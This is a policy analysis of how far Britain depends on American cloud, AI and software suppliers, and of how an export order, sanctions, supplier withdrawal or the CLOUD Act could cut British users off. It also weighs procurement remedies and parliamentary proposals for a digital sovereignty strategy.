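On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, all of them American according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Until then, American and British users had been equally cut off. Allies fell behind only when the US government began to relax the order, restoring access for some American defenders but not for British ones.

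Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said a licence was "no longer required" for either model. He also confirmed the change on X, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By then, Anthropic had trained an extra filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. DW reports that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

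Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, although the law no longer required a licence. The US government therefore kept some influence over access after giving up its formal control.

In late June, OpenAI limited its next release, the GPT-5.6 models, to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (informationmatters, 2026) reports that the restriction lasted twelve days, until the Commerce Department cleared the models on 9 July. Such a request leaves British customers with no order to challenge in court. But this one delayed a new product, and nobody in Britain lost a service they were already using.

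### Sanctions and the International Criminal Court

Sanctions, unlike export controls, target the customer. When the US Treasury puts a person, company or institution on a list, American companies must stop doing business with it unless they have permission. Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, so a government could use sanctions without relying on the disputed theory about exports. The suspension of services to Russian companies in 2022, which Boost cited in December, shows that sanctions can work on a large scale.

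In March 2026 the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley suggested to the Commons that sovereign technology should mean technology that a foreign power could not switch off. He compared the danger to what had happened to the International Criminal Court's Microsoft systems (Hansard, 2026).

In February 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, the British barrister Karim Khan, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's Prime Minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. Its reply leaves unclear whether Microsoft or the court closed the account.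 If Microsoft's statement is accurate, Khan lost his email but the court kept its systems.

Neither British citizenship nor working in an allied country protected Khan, so his case is a warning to any British official whose work angers the US government. It is much weaker evidence of a threat to the National Health Service, because the US would have to put NHS bodies or the British state itself on a list it normally uses against adversaries.

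### Suppliers that withdraw or fail

A supplier can also cut Britain off without any government's involvement. It can end a contract, retire a product, forbid a particular use or leave Britain out of a launch. Anthropic may have acted on its own in September when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release tests. Anthropic had not explained the decision, which may instead have been a response to official pressure. British officials reportedly feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, but the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model only the week before, so any such shift was far from uniform.

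A supplier's restrictions on use matter most for defence. Chatham House reports that on 5 June, a week before the export order, a US national security directive required government agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. If the US government considers such limits unacceptable, British forces that rely on the same companies have reason to check their own contracts.

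A supplier can also run out of money. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper on access to frontier models (the most capable available at a given time), warns that the leading AI laboratories are commercially fragile. They borrow and spend far ahead of their earnings, so they depend on investors' confidence. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that some AI services could cease trading, but think it more likely that another company would buy a failing laboratory, which would change operating costs and the pace of development. British customers might then face higher prices or slower improvement, but they would probably not lose the service overnight. Switching to a smaller British supplier would not remove the risk of insolvency, because that supplier could fail too.

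### Why the CLOUD Act is a different matter

Boost's October article cited the CLOUD Act to support his claim about a foreign kill switch. Congress passed the Act in 2018, while Microsoft was contesting an American warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. The Act settled the question in the government's favour, so data residency, the physical location of the data, is no defence against a valid demand.

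A House of Lords Library briefing quotes Civo's warning about this power. It also reports that in June 2025 the legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent.

A hospital can carry on working after its provider discloses its records, and its staff may never learn that anyone else has a copy. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who distinguish two ways a country at the centre of a network can use its position. It can monitor what passes through the network, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The CLOUD Act is an example of monitoring, while the June order shut people out.

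Disclosure and closure also need different precautions. A hospital can make disclosed records unreadable by encrypting them and keeping the only keys, but its supplier could still close the account. A spare copy with another company would protect the hospital against closure but would not make its records more private. Boost is right that both powers come from American jurisdiction over the supplier, and that using a supplier outside it would reduce both risks. But the power of US authorities to demand data does not make them more likely to stop a service.

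### How the routes compare

The routes differ most in how much time they leave a British customer to prepare. The table includes the CLOUD Act for contrast.

| Route | Speed and warning | Legal challenge | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control order | Took hours in June, with no warning to customers | In US courts, probably too slow to prevent disruption | The supplier's other products, and open-weight models already downloaded |
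| Informal US government request | Delays a launch, sometimes with little notice | Little to challenge, because there is no order | Everything already in use |
| Sanctions | Can take effect at once, though a political dispute often comes first | Request to the US Treasury for removal from the list, or a case in US courts | Services to customers who are not on the list |
| Supplier's own decision | Depends largely on the contract | A contract claim, if the supplier has broken its terms | Other suppliers' services |
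| Supplier's insolvency | Often follows months of visible trouble | A claim for money, which may not restore the service | Whatever a buyer or administrator keeps open |
| CLOUD Act demand | The customer may never know | The provider can object in a US court | Everything |

An export control order is the hardest kind of cutoff to prepare for. A contract helps little because the supplier is obeying the law, and a British court could not lift the order. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies' continuity plans had not allowed for a healthy supplier that was legally unable to serve them. The best protection is a substitute that already works. In June most users could switch to Anthropic's older models, but an order covering all of a company's products would block its older models too.

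### From two AI models to infrastructure and defence

The June order establishes part of Boost's premise, that the US government can stop a technology service in Britain within hours, even when it has no dispute with Britain, and might not exempt an ally. Because the order covered foreigners wherever they were, running the models on servers in Slough would not have helped.

The June order is much weaker evidence about infrastructure than about new AI models. The two models had been on the market for three days, and no one has identified an essential British service that failed without them. An electricity company that keeps its customer records, control software and backups with one hyperscaler would have no earlier version to go back to if its account closed. The damage would be far greater than in June, but so would the harm to the United States, and the order is little guide to whether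 a US government would accept that harm. The fears of a cut-off that Proton's survey found among British firms are therefore well founded for new AI models but more speculative for their other systems.

Building more data centres in Britain would not by itself remove the risk. Foreign companies own or control much of the computing capacity there, so access to it could still depend on decisions made abroad, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

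For defence, the June episode points more to a gradual loss of advantage than to a sudden blackout. If British defenders lose the newest models while their attackers keep using comparable ones, British networks become easier to break into over time. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as a future danger, because basic security failings still cause most successful intrusions. The episode did not involve switching off any weapon or military communications system.

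A US government has strong reasons not to go further. American technology companies earn much of their money abroad, and foreign customers will look elsewhere if they cannot rely on the service. In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. In June, more than 80 cyber security leaders urged the US government to drop the order, noting that a comparable Chinese model remained freely available. Allies also objected, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

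These pressures did not prevent the order, and it is hard to tell how much they shortened it. In its account, Anthropic credits the new filter and its talks with the US government, and does not mention pressure from allies. The courts had little time to act, and Kessler's evidence suggests that one department could make the decision without the others.

A deliberate cut-off of British infrastructure would also hurt American companies that operate in Britain and disrupt joint military and intelligence work. It seems unlikely without a serious breach between the two governments. A careless cut-off seems more likely, because the June order hit Britain by accident. The possibility of a cut-off might also make a British government more willing to give way to Washington in a trade dispute, though there is no sign that this happened in June.

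### The comparison with satellite navigation

Woodward and Rogoyski see a precedent for such fears in satellite navigation. For years, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility led Europe to create Galileo, China to develop BeiDou and Russia to restore GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe went ahead despite decades of alliance with Washington because, in their view, assurances of continued access are never fully credible. They think the problem is worse for AI because the technology belongs to private firms that also answer to shareholders and creditors.

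They address the lesson mainly to the United States. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises it by saying that unexplained restrictions encourage costly duplication, even by allies. The comparison explains well why the brief, accidental loss of two AI models so alarmed allied governments.

The comparison with satellite navigation is less helpful as a guide to what Britain should build. A navigation system does a fairly fixed job, so a working rival stays useful for many years, and an ordinary phone can use several systems at once. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of frontier AI multiplies by two to three and a half each year, so a country that matched the June models would soon have to spend far more to keep up. Partly for this reason, they favour running models locally and negotiating guaranteed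 access over building a British frontier model.

Sharing the cost with allies does not remove the risk either. Britain helped to pay for Galileo as a member of the European Union and lost access to its encrypted service for governments after leaving.

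## How far Britain depends on foreign suppliers and why firms stay with them

The harm from a foreign cut-off would depend on what British organisations get from abroad and how soon they could replace it. A hospital that books appointments online depends on a chip designer, a data centre owner, a cloud company, the makers of its office software and perhaps an AI developer. Some of these suppliers could stop the hospital's work within minutes, but it could keep running for years after others withdrew. Boost's second premise does not distinguish between these kinds of reliance.

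### Chips

Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run advanced AI models, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. British cloud companies such as Civo buy the same chips as their American rivals. ITPro reports that Vera Rubin, the next system Civo will offer, also uses Nvidia's central processors.

Boost wrote in October that Britain already has companies that "own the full tech stack required to power modern enterprise". Civo owns the chips it has bought, but it cannot make more. Madders, who co-founded the competing hosting company Hyve, is more candid about this in *UK boards must wake up to the risk of sovereignty washing*, which argues that a claim to sovereignty should cover every link in the chain behind a service, including the hardware. Hyve would also gain if customers left the hyperscalers.

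If the US government banned chip sales to Britain, new deliveries would stop first. Chips already in British data centres would keep working, though they might miss software updates. Civo could still serve its current customers but would struggle to equip its planned sites, and its older chips would gradually fall behind.

### Data centres

Britain had 348 working data centre sites at the end of 2025, with about 2.0 gigawatts of electrical capacity, according to *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026) by the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy (CITP). The analysis counts 117 operators, but the ten largest groups hold about three-fifths of the capacity. They include Amazon, the American property companies Equinix and Digital Realty, and NTT of Japan. The analysis also describes the sites as almost entirely owned or controlled by a few global companies. That seems too strong, because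 more than a hundred smaller operators hold the other two-fifths of the capacity.

Foreign ownership matters less for data centres than for the other layers. Only 16 of the sites are hyperscale, and 65% are buildings where customers rent space and power and can choose their own network provider. Many of those customers own the machines inside. If an American owner had to stop serving Britain, the building, its staff and its power supply would still be in the country, where British courts and ministers could act.

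New construction would probably stop first, which would matter a good deal because developers are building or planning another 11.75 gigawatts, nearly six times current national capacity. Civo's first new site will open with 8 megawatts, or 0.4% of current capacity.

### Cloud services

Cloud companies rent out computing over the internet, and a customer can lose the service as soon as its supplier closes the account. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and that spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020.

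The CMA divides the market into infrastructure services, which provide raw processing, storage and networking, and platform services, which provide ready-made tools for building and running applications. It published each company's 2024 share as a range for the UK and the European Economic Area combined.

| Company | Infrastructure | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services | 30–40% | 10–20% |
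| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| All three, adding the ranges | 65–90% | 35–60% |

Boost's October article says the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft control 70–90% of the UK cloud market. That range matches the regulator's provisional figures, which Lewis Silkin's *Tomorrow's outlook cloudy with a chance of savings* (2025) reports as 40–50% for Amazon and 30–40% for Microsoft. The final decision, published more than a year before Boost's article, lowered the estimate of Amazon's share, so the combined range is now 60–80%. Both ranges cover only infrastructure services, but in platform services the two companies have 30–50%.

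In another article, Boost gives three companies a combined share of up to 90%. That is the top of the range for infrastructure, and it would be accurate only if all three companies were at the top of their own ranges. His figures are therefore too high or too selective, but by the corrected figures, two American companies still have most of the infrastructure market.

The three companies' share also understates the dependence on American suppliers, since the smaller providers Oracle and IBM are American too. The platform market is less diverse than it looks in the figures, because many smaller platform companies run their products on infrastructure rented from a hyperscaler. If Amazon's infrastructure stopped, some competing platforms would stop working too.

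The world market is also concentrated. A House of Lords Library briefing reports that the same three companies held almost two-thirds of it in 2025, and that the only non-American companies in the top eight were Chinese. A British customer that wants a very large supplier from a friendly country other than the United States therefore has almost no options.

If access were cut off, anything that needs a live connection would stop first, and customers would also lose any backups they kept in the same account.

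### AI models

The most capable AI models that British firms use come mainly from American developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The House of Lords Library cites *Forbes* magazine's April 2026 list of the 50 most promising private AI companies, 44 of which have their headquarters in the United States. Britain has one, Synthesia, which makes video avatars. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised $242.6 billion, about 80% of the total for all 50 companies.

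The list is a rough guide because it measures investors' enthusiasm rather than British use. It also leaves out Google, the American owner of the London laboratory DeepMind, and can leave out Chinese companies because of how their owners structure them.

A cut-off would first stop products that send each request to the developer's own servers. Many firms could fall back on an older model, as they could in June. A firm would have more trouble if it had built AI agents around one company's models and lost access to all those models, because it would have to retest the agents with a replacement before trusting them with customers' data.

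### Office software and logins

Britain's widest dependence on a foreign supplier may be on Microsoft's business software. The CMA estimates that more than a million British businesses and public bodies use it, with around 20 million monthly users. The software includes Word, Excel and Outlook, as well as the systems that check who is allowed to log in. Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026) lists two of these login systems, Entra and Active Directory, among the products under investigation.

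Entra runs in Microsoft's cloud. An employer can use it to control access to software from many other companies, so losing it could lock staff out of an application that still worked on a British server. Active Directory can run on an organisation's own machines, so it would be much harder to switch off from abroad. Copies of Word already on people's computers would keep working for a while.

Email would be among the first services lost, and a department that lost its email and logins at the same time would find it hard even to organise a response. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* examined the email records of 19 government departments and 10 councils and found that they relied heavily on American companies for their mailboxes and the gateways that handle their messages. These records show who delivers the email, but not which companies run the tax or benefits systems.

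### Public services

Parliament's most prominent warning about this reliance came in June, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026). Nation.Cymru's *MPs warn Palantir's role in public services is 'unacceptable point of weakness'* quotes the committee as calling reliance on a few American providers "a clear vulnerability" that leaves plans for digital public services "potentially at the mercy of foreign actors". The committee also called the government "worryingly comfortable" with the arrangement.

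The committee was most concerned about Palantir, an American data analysis company whose software joins up data across the NHS in England. It wants the government to use a break clause in February 2027 to end the contract. The committee objects partly to Palantir's politics and its work for the US military and immigration services. Those are reasons to replace Palantir, possibly with another American company, but they add little to the case that Britain might be cut off.

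A contract at HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority, illustrates the committee's broader worry. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reports that the department gave Amazon a ten-year deal worth £472 million in March 2026. Amazon was the only bidder. The department will probably find it even harder to attract a competing bid in 2036, after another decade of building on Amazon's services.

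Estimates of the public sector's annual cloud spending differ tenfold. Computer Weekly's report on the committee's findings gives about £10 billion, while a government blog post, *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025), gives more than £1 billion. The larger figure cannot refer to cloud services as the CMA defines them, because it would leave almost nothing for the country's banks, retailers and manufacturers. It is close to the £9.9 billion in The Next Web's *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* (2026), which counts payments to hyperscalers and to companies that resell their products. That total probably includes a lot of ordinary software and services.

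The Next Web also reports that 95% of public bodies spent money on hyperscale cloud in 2023/24. A council with one small subscription counts the same in that figure as a department that runs everything on Amazon. A better measure of how deeply the public sector relies on cloud is the share of its IT systems that run on cloud services, which is about 60% according to another government post, *Government's Cloud First policy is 12* (2025). Losing a cloud account would not shut down the other 40%, but some of those systems would still fail in a cut-off, since many probably use Microsoft software.

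These figures don't show which services would fail first. The government has analysed the "chronic risks" facing the country, including the dominance of global technology companies, but keeps the analysis secret. Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* reports that four MPs asked ministers in April to publish it, arguing that other European countries discuss the subject openly.

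### Banks

Financial regulators have gone further than the rest of government. The Treasury designated the British or European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the first critical third parties, with effect from 13 July 2026. These are suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system's stability. The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle 'critical'* (2026) reports a Treasury estimate that two-thirds of UK firms rely on the same handful of cloud providers, so one failure could affect many firms at once.

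The Bank of England and two other regulators can now demand information from the four companies, assess how well they would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for them. This oversight covers only the important services the companies sell to the financial sector, according to the Treasury's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The Financial Conduct Authority's guidance, *Critical third parties*, adds that banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

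The designation supports Boost's point about dependence, since the Treasury would not have made it if banks could easily do without these companies. But the Treasury's stated worry is operational disruption, such as a technical failure that takes several banks offline. The new powers should help with that, though they would help less if the US government ordered the American parent companies to stop serving British banks. The regulators could at least use their powers to find out beforehand how the companies would handle such an order.

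### How customers become locked in

Lock-in usually builds up through a series of sensible decisions. Suppose Amazon offers a new British retailer cloud credits, which let it use Amazon's services free up to a set value, to run its online shop. The retailer accepts because money is tight. Boost describes credits as a way to reel customers in. The CMA accepted that smaller cloud companies may be unable to match them. It concluded that credits were not harming competition but could if they became more generous.

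The retailer's engineers then need a database and a way to manage logins. Amazon offers its own versions of both, which are quick to set up and work well together. Other companies offer similar tools, but their features and commands differ, so the retailer would have to change its software to use them. Each new feature the engineers build with Amazon's tools adds to the software they would have to change if the retailer left.

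Meanwhile, the shop collects years of orders, photographs and customer records. Cloud companies have traditionally charged a fee, called an egress fee, for moving data out. The CMA found that these fees most affect smaller customers and those that store a lot of data relative to their spending.

If the retailer also uses Microsoft products such as Windows Server, their licence terms give it a reason to choose Microsoft's cloud. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for its software than it charges some customers of its own cloud. In most cases, customers also cannot take licences they already own to Amazon or Google. The CMA found that these terms harm Microsoft's competitors, but those competitors are American too. Changing the terms could therefore move a lot of business between American companies without bringing much of it to Britain.

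By now the retailer's staff know Amazon's systems thoroughly but have little knowledge of other companies' systems. To move, the retailer would have to retrain them or hire new people, and run the shop on unfamiliar technology during its busiest months. It may also have promised to spend a certain amount with Amazon in return for a discount. The CMA found that these agreements were widespread but concluded that competitors could still profitably bid against them.

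Fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider in a year. A firm may stay because leaving is expensive, because the service is good, or both, and the switching rate alone doesn't show which. Customers told the CMA that they valued the hyperscalers' quality and new products, so not all of those who stay are trapped. But the CMA also found that barriers to switching lock customers into their first choice of provider. As an illustration, it calculated that if weak competition made prices 5% too high, UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year.

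### The regulator's response

The panel that ran the CMA's inquiry recommended in July 2025 that the regulator consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services. A company with this status has to follow rules the CMA writes for it. The CMA's board chose a softer approach in March 2026, accepting voluntary steps from both companies on egress fees and on connecting their clouds to others, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The CMA kept the option of a formal investigation, and opened one into Microsoft's business software in May.

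Boost predicted that voluntary arrangements would "not provide real impact", according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. The CMA partly agrees, and its *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records that in October it thought Microsoft and Amazon could do more, and that in November it asked cloud developers for evidence about two technologies. These were the systems that control who can use what, and Kubernetes, free software that helps applications run on different companies' machines.

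Also in October, the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* quotes Microsoft's reply that its products are "open and interoperable". A final decision is due by 13 February 2027. *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that the proposal would also let the CMA act on the licences that make Microsoft's software more expensive on other clouds.

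All this is competition policy, and it reduces foreign dependence only as a side effect. Amazon and Microsoft are linking their data centres to each other's and to Google's. A British bank that spreads its work across all three will be better protected if one of them fails, but an American order that binds all three would still stop all of that work. Easier switching may also lead some customers of British providers to move to Amazon.

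### Moving 500 terabytes

Suppose a British firm keeps 500 terabytes (500,000 gigabytes) of data with Amazon and wants to move it to a British provider. At an assumed average rate of 5p a gigabyte, Amazon would charge £25,000 for the transfer.

Under the March terms, the firm should pay nothing. Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers who are switching, for at least 180 days. The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* reports that the offer also covers customers who move a single service and leave the rest where it is.

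The firm also has to finish the transfer in time. Moving 500 terabytes over a connection that carries one gigabit a second would take about 46 days at full speed, or 93 days at half speed. Both fit within the 180-day limit, but the limit was 60 days when the CMA examined Google's free switching programme for its 2025 decision, according to the CMA's *Appendix N*. The slower transfer would have missed that deadline. A connection ten times as fast would take under five days at full speed.

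Most of the firm's expense would come from adapting its software and paying two providers during the move. If four engineers, each costing £100,000 a year, took six months to adapt the software, the work would cost £200,000. Keeping the old service alongside the new one for three months, at £20,000 a month, would add £60,000. On these assumptions the move costs £260,000, and the old egress fee would have raised the total by less than a tenth. For a film archive, which has huge files and little software to adapt, the fee may have been the main obstacle, and the new terms remove it.

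The engineering cost may fall too. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of switching "at least to a degree". If they halved the engineering cost in this example, the firm would save £100,000, four times the assumed egress fee.

The free transfer does much less to prepare for a sudden cut-off. Once Amazon has closed an account, the customer cannot use the 180-day offer to collect its data, so it would need an up-to-date copy with another provider beforehand. Sending regular copies while remaining an Amazon customer does not count as switching. The two companies agreed to lower their fees for using several clouds at once, but not to abolish them, so firms that keep such a copy, which is the most sensible precaution, still pay a charge that departing customers avoid.

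### What the surveys can tell us

Two surveys appear often in this debate. Civo commissioned one and Proton published the other, and both companies sell alternatives to American services.

For Civo's *The digital sovereignty revolution* (2026), researchers surveyed 1,000 IT leaders in the UK, including technology chiefs, security chiefs and the people who design cloud systems. The report does not include the wording of the questions. It gives these main results:

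- 66% would consider switching cloud providers to regain control.
- 15% have successfully moved to a domestic provider.
- 28% expect to rely more deeply on American hyperscalers, up from 12% a year earlier.
- About a quarter believe they could leave a major American provider.

Civo's and ITPro's headlines overstate the 66% figure. People who "would consider" switching have not decided to do it, and the survey statement does not exclude switching from Microsoft to Google. Civo headed its press release *Two-thirds of UK businesses want to switch cloud providers*, and ITPro headlined its article *Two thirds of UK enterprises want to ditch US cloud providers*. ITPro also describes the 28% as firms that are already more deeply entrenched, whereas in Civo's report they are firms that expect to be.

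The 15% figure is hard to reconcile with the CMA's finding on switching. If fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year, it would take more than 15 years for 15% to do so, even if they all chose British companies. Some of Civo's respondents may have moved only part of their work, or moved it from their own machines rather than from another cloud. The sample may also include an unusually high share of people interested in sovereignty.

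Civo blames lock-in for keeping firms that want to switch suppliers from doing so. Its report also gives a simpler explanation, that many IT leaders do not know credible British alternatives exist. The 28% could also include satisfied customers, since a firm that likes Microsoft's AI tools may well plan to buy more of them. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations, though they call for different remedies. For example, removing egress fees would not help a firm that does not know about the British alternatives.

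Proton surveyed 1,500 businesses in the UK, France and Germany. ITPro's *US cloud 'kill switch' is as dangerous as ransomware, European businesses fear* reports that 74% were at least somewhat concerned about a cut-off of their technology services, roughly the same level of concern as for ransomware. One in twenty were not concerned at all. The 74% combines three countries and includes businesses that were only "somewhat" concerned, so it is weak evidence of serious alarm in Britain.

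Neither survey can show how likely a cut-off is. An IT manager knows which suppliers the company uses but has no special knowledge of what an American president will do. Concern about a cut-off equalled concern about ransomware, even though criminals attack British organisations with ransomware all the time and the June order is the only recent case of the US government cutting ordinary British customers off from a service. People who study the question also disagree. The House of Lords Library quotes the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, warning that President Trump could "swiftly close down the UK's government" in a dispute, and Matthias Bauer of the European Centre for International Political Economy, who is "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would do so.

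Proton's survey is better evidence of how respondents have prepared. It found that 44% had a written continuity plan that they tested regularly, while 55% thought they would have to shut within a day of losing cloud and digital services. Three-quarters of the British firms said they would switch to another provider if they lost access. But a firm that needs six months to switch and can survive for only one day would have to do most of the work before losing access.

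## Buying British technology first

Boost's main remedy for this dependence is to change what the government buys. He told ITPro that a kill switch "must be paired with procurement policy that puts UK-built, sovereign technology first", but he did not say how strong the preference should be. A policy could break ties in favour of British bidders, give them extra marks or exclude foreign companies.

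Any of these would apply mainly to public bodies. Banks and retailers can choose their own suppliers, so a procurement policy would help them only indirectly, if public orders allowed British suppliers to grow and offer a better service.

### How a public body chooses a supplier

The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, governs most large public contracts outside Scotland, which has its own rules. Suppose a government department needs cloud hosting for a benefits website. It writes a specification, publishes a notice inviting bids and checks that the bidders are fit to hold a public contract. It then scores the bids against published criteria and chooses the "most advantageous tender", which need not be the cheapest. A losing bidder can go to court if the department broke the rules. Departments often shorten the process by buying through a framework, a list of suppliers that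 have already agreed to standard terms.

The specification matters most, because it determines who can bid. Under the Act, buyers must describe the performance they need and generally can't specify a place of origin. The department can't ask for "a British cloud", but it can require suppliers to keep the data in the UK if the work justifies it. It must also consider splitting a large contract into lots that smaller companies could manage. Amazon was the only bidder for its deal with HM Revenue & Customs, so this would have mattered more there than extra marks for British companies.

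Award criteria must relate to the subject of the contract and be proportionate to it. The department could give marks for how quickly the website would recover if a foreign supplier withdrew, but marks for the nationality of a company's shareholders would be much harder to defend.

The Act also lets a buyer exclude a supplier that threatens national security, and ministers can bar such a supplier from specified kinds of public contract. These powers suit a company suspected of spying, but would be a poor fit for Amazon, whose services British banks depend on.

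Reserved contracts offer little help. The Act allows buyers to reserve some work for organisations that employ disabled or disadvantaged people, and some for employee-led mutuals, but it has no such category for British companies. Central government can reserve contracts worth less than about £135,000 for suppliers based in the UK. Under Cabinet Office guidance, that depends on where a supplier does business, regardless of who owns it, so a hyperscaler's British subsidiary could qualify.

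However, the law may not be the main reason public bodies buy American technology. Civo's *Why the UK Public Sector Must Put Sovereignty at the Heart of AI Strategy* (2025) blames convenience and the upfront credits that hyperscalers offer. If that is right, better purchasing could achieve a good deal within the present rules. In the Commons debate of 16 June, recorded by UK Parliament, Onwurah said she had spent seven years asking how far the government depended on Amazon and Microsoft, and that nobody in government tracked this. Crown Hosting, a data centre company that the government part-owns, hosts only 4% of the government's older services. She also passed on the Open Cloud Coalition's suggestion that departments should have to re-tender high-risk or very large contracts. Google, which belongs to the coalition along with Civo, might well win some of those contracts.

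### What trade agreements forbid

Britain, the United States, the European Union and Japan all belong to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. Members open many of their larger public contracts, including those for computer services, to each other's suppliers and must treat those suppliers no worse than their own. The Procurement Act writes this into domestic law by forbidding buyers to discriminate against suppliers from countries that have such agreements with Britain.

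The agreement also bars members from getting around this rule by treating a locally established company worse because it is foreign-owned, or by requiring local content as a condition of winning a contract. A hospital that accepted bids only from British-owned cloud companies would probably break the agreement, whether Amazon bid from Seattle or through a subsidiary in London.

China is not a member, so a British buyer has much more freedom to reject a Chinese cloud company than an American one. But Boost's targets are the American companies.

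Turobov (2025), in a post for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, proposes a stronger version of Boost's policy, in which a rising percentage of public spending on AI would have to go to domestic firms that offer guarantees about control of data. This quota would give British companies a predictable market, which extra marks in individual competitions would not. But it would be very close to what the agreement is meant to prevent, unless ministers confined it to small contracts or to work with a genuine security purpose.

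Security is the main exception. The Act exempts a contract if the buyer decides that national security requires it, and the trade agreement lets members protect purchases "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". A government has a strong case for using these exceptions to buy software for military command, a plausible case for systems that balance the electricity grid, and a weak case for a website that takes hospital bookings. Boost's September comments covered infrastructure, defence and the whole digital economy, and the exceptions are hardest to use for the last of these.

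Defence policy is already moving in the direction he favours. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, an analysis by the American research institute CSIS, notes that the 2025 Defence Industrial Strategy called British sovereign capability "the cornerstone of national security". It also describes a £900 million purchasing framework that has put 26 suppliers under contract to provide AI decision support for an army targeting programme. Such a framework can keep several suppliers available at once, which is useful whether or not they are British.

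### The sovereignty strategy in Parliament

The Bill that carried the kill switch amendments also drew a proposal similar to Boost's procurement policy. Before the Bill's first full debate in January, the campaign group Open Rights Group's *Digital Sovereignty Briefing on the Cybersecurity Bill* had asked how the government could secure essential services that depend on American vendors. Its main example was Microsoft and the International Criminal Court, though it described a wider switch-off than the evidence supports.

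The Liberal Democrat MP Freddie van Mierlo brought the idea to the Commons committee on 24 February, according to UK Parliament. His new clause 13 would have given ministers 12 months to publish a statement of their plans on foreign interference, including risks from procurement and from reliance on foreign technology. If they found risks from reliance, they would have had to say whether they meant to support domestic alternatives, but the clause would not have required them to do so. Van Mierlo argued that replacing high-risk foreign vendors with trusted British ones would improve security and create skilled jobs.

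Narayan, replying for the government, said that the intelligence agencies already assessed these threats and that the Bill's new powers of direction would serve as a backstop. He also objected to the drafting because the clause covered every network in the country, whereas the Bill concerns only regulated organisations, and because it dealt with government procurement, although the Bill does not fully regulate the government's own systems. He is right about procurement, but this also means the Bill could do little for Boost's policy, since the departments whose purchasing Boost most wants to change are largely outside it.

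Victoria Collins, another Liberal Democrat, moved a stronger version in June. It limited the clause to regulated organisations and their critical suppliers, which met Narayan's first objection, but it still focused on government purchasing. It also replaced the question of whether to support British technology with a commitment to prioritise "technologies developed in the UK by UK organisations". The resulting Digital Sovereignty Strategy would have had to explain how the government would reduce its dependence on foreign-owned providers.

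This was close to a legal version of Boost's procurement demand. Collins supported it by citing a Civo study in which 83% of British IT decision-makers worried about how world events affect their control of data. She complained that British technology firms were selling to other governments while their own government overlooked them.

An MP asked Collins what a sovereignty policy could do about the prevalence of Taiwanese chips. She replied that Britain needed a strategy so that ministers could decide what mattered most and work with other countries on the rest. Her answer is reasonable for a strategy, which can leave some dependence in place. It is less help to a hospital buyer, who would need to know whether a British company running on Taiwanese-made chips counted as British, because the clause did not define a UK organisation.

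New clause 16, a rival text also before MPs, would have required a sovereignty strategy built around open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, use and change. It defined sovereignty as reliable access to technology and control over it, without mentioning who made it. A British team could keep maintaining such software even if its original developers were American and withdrew. The hospital would still need somewhere to run the software and people who understood it, so the clause also called for an assessment of the developers available in Britain.

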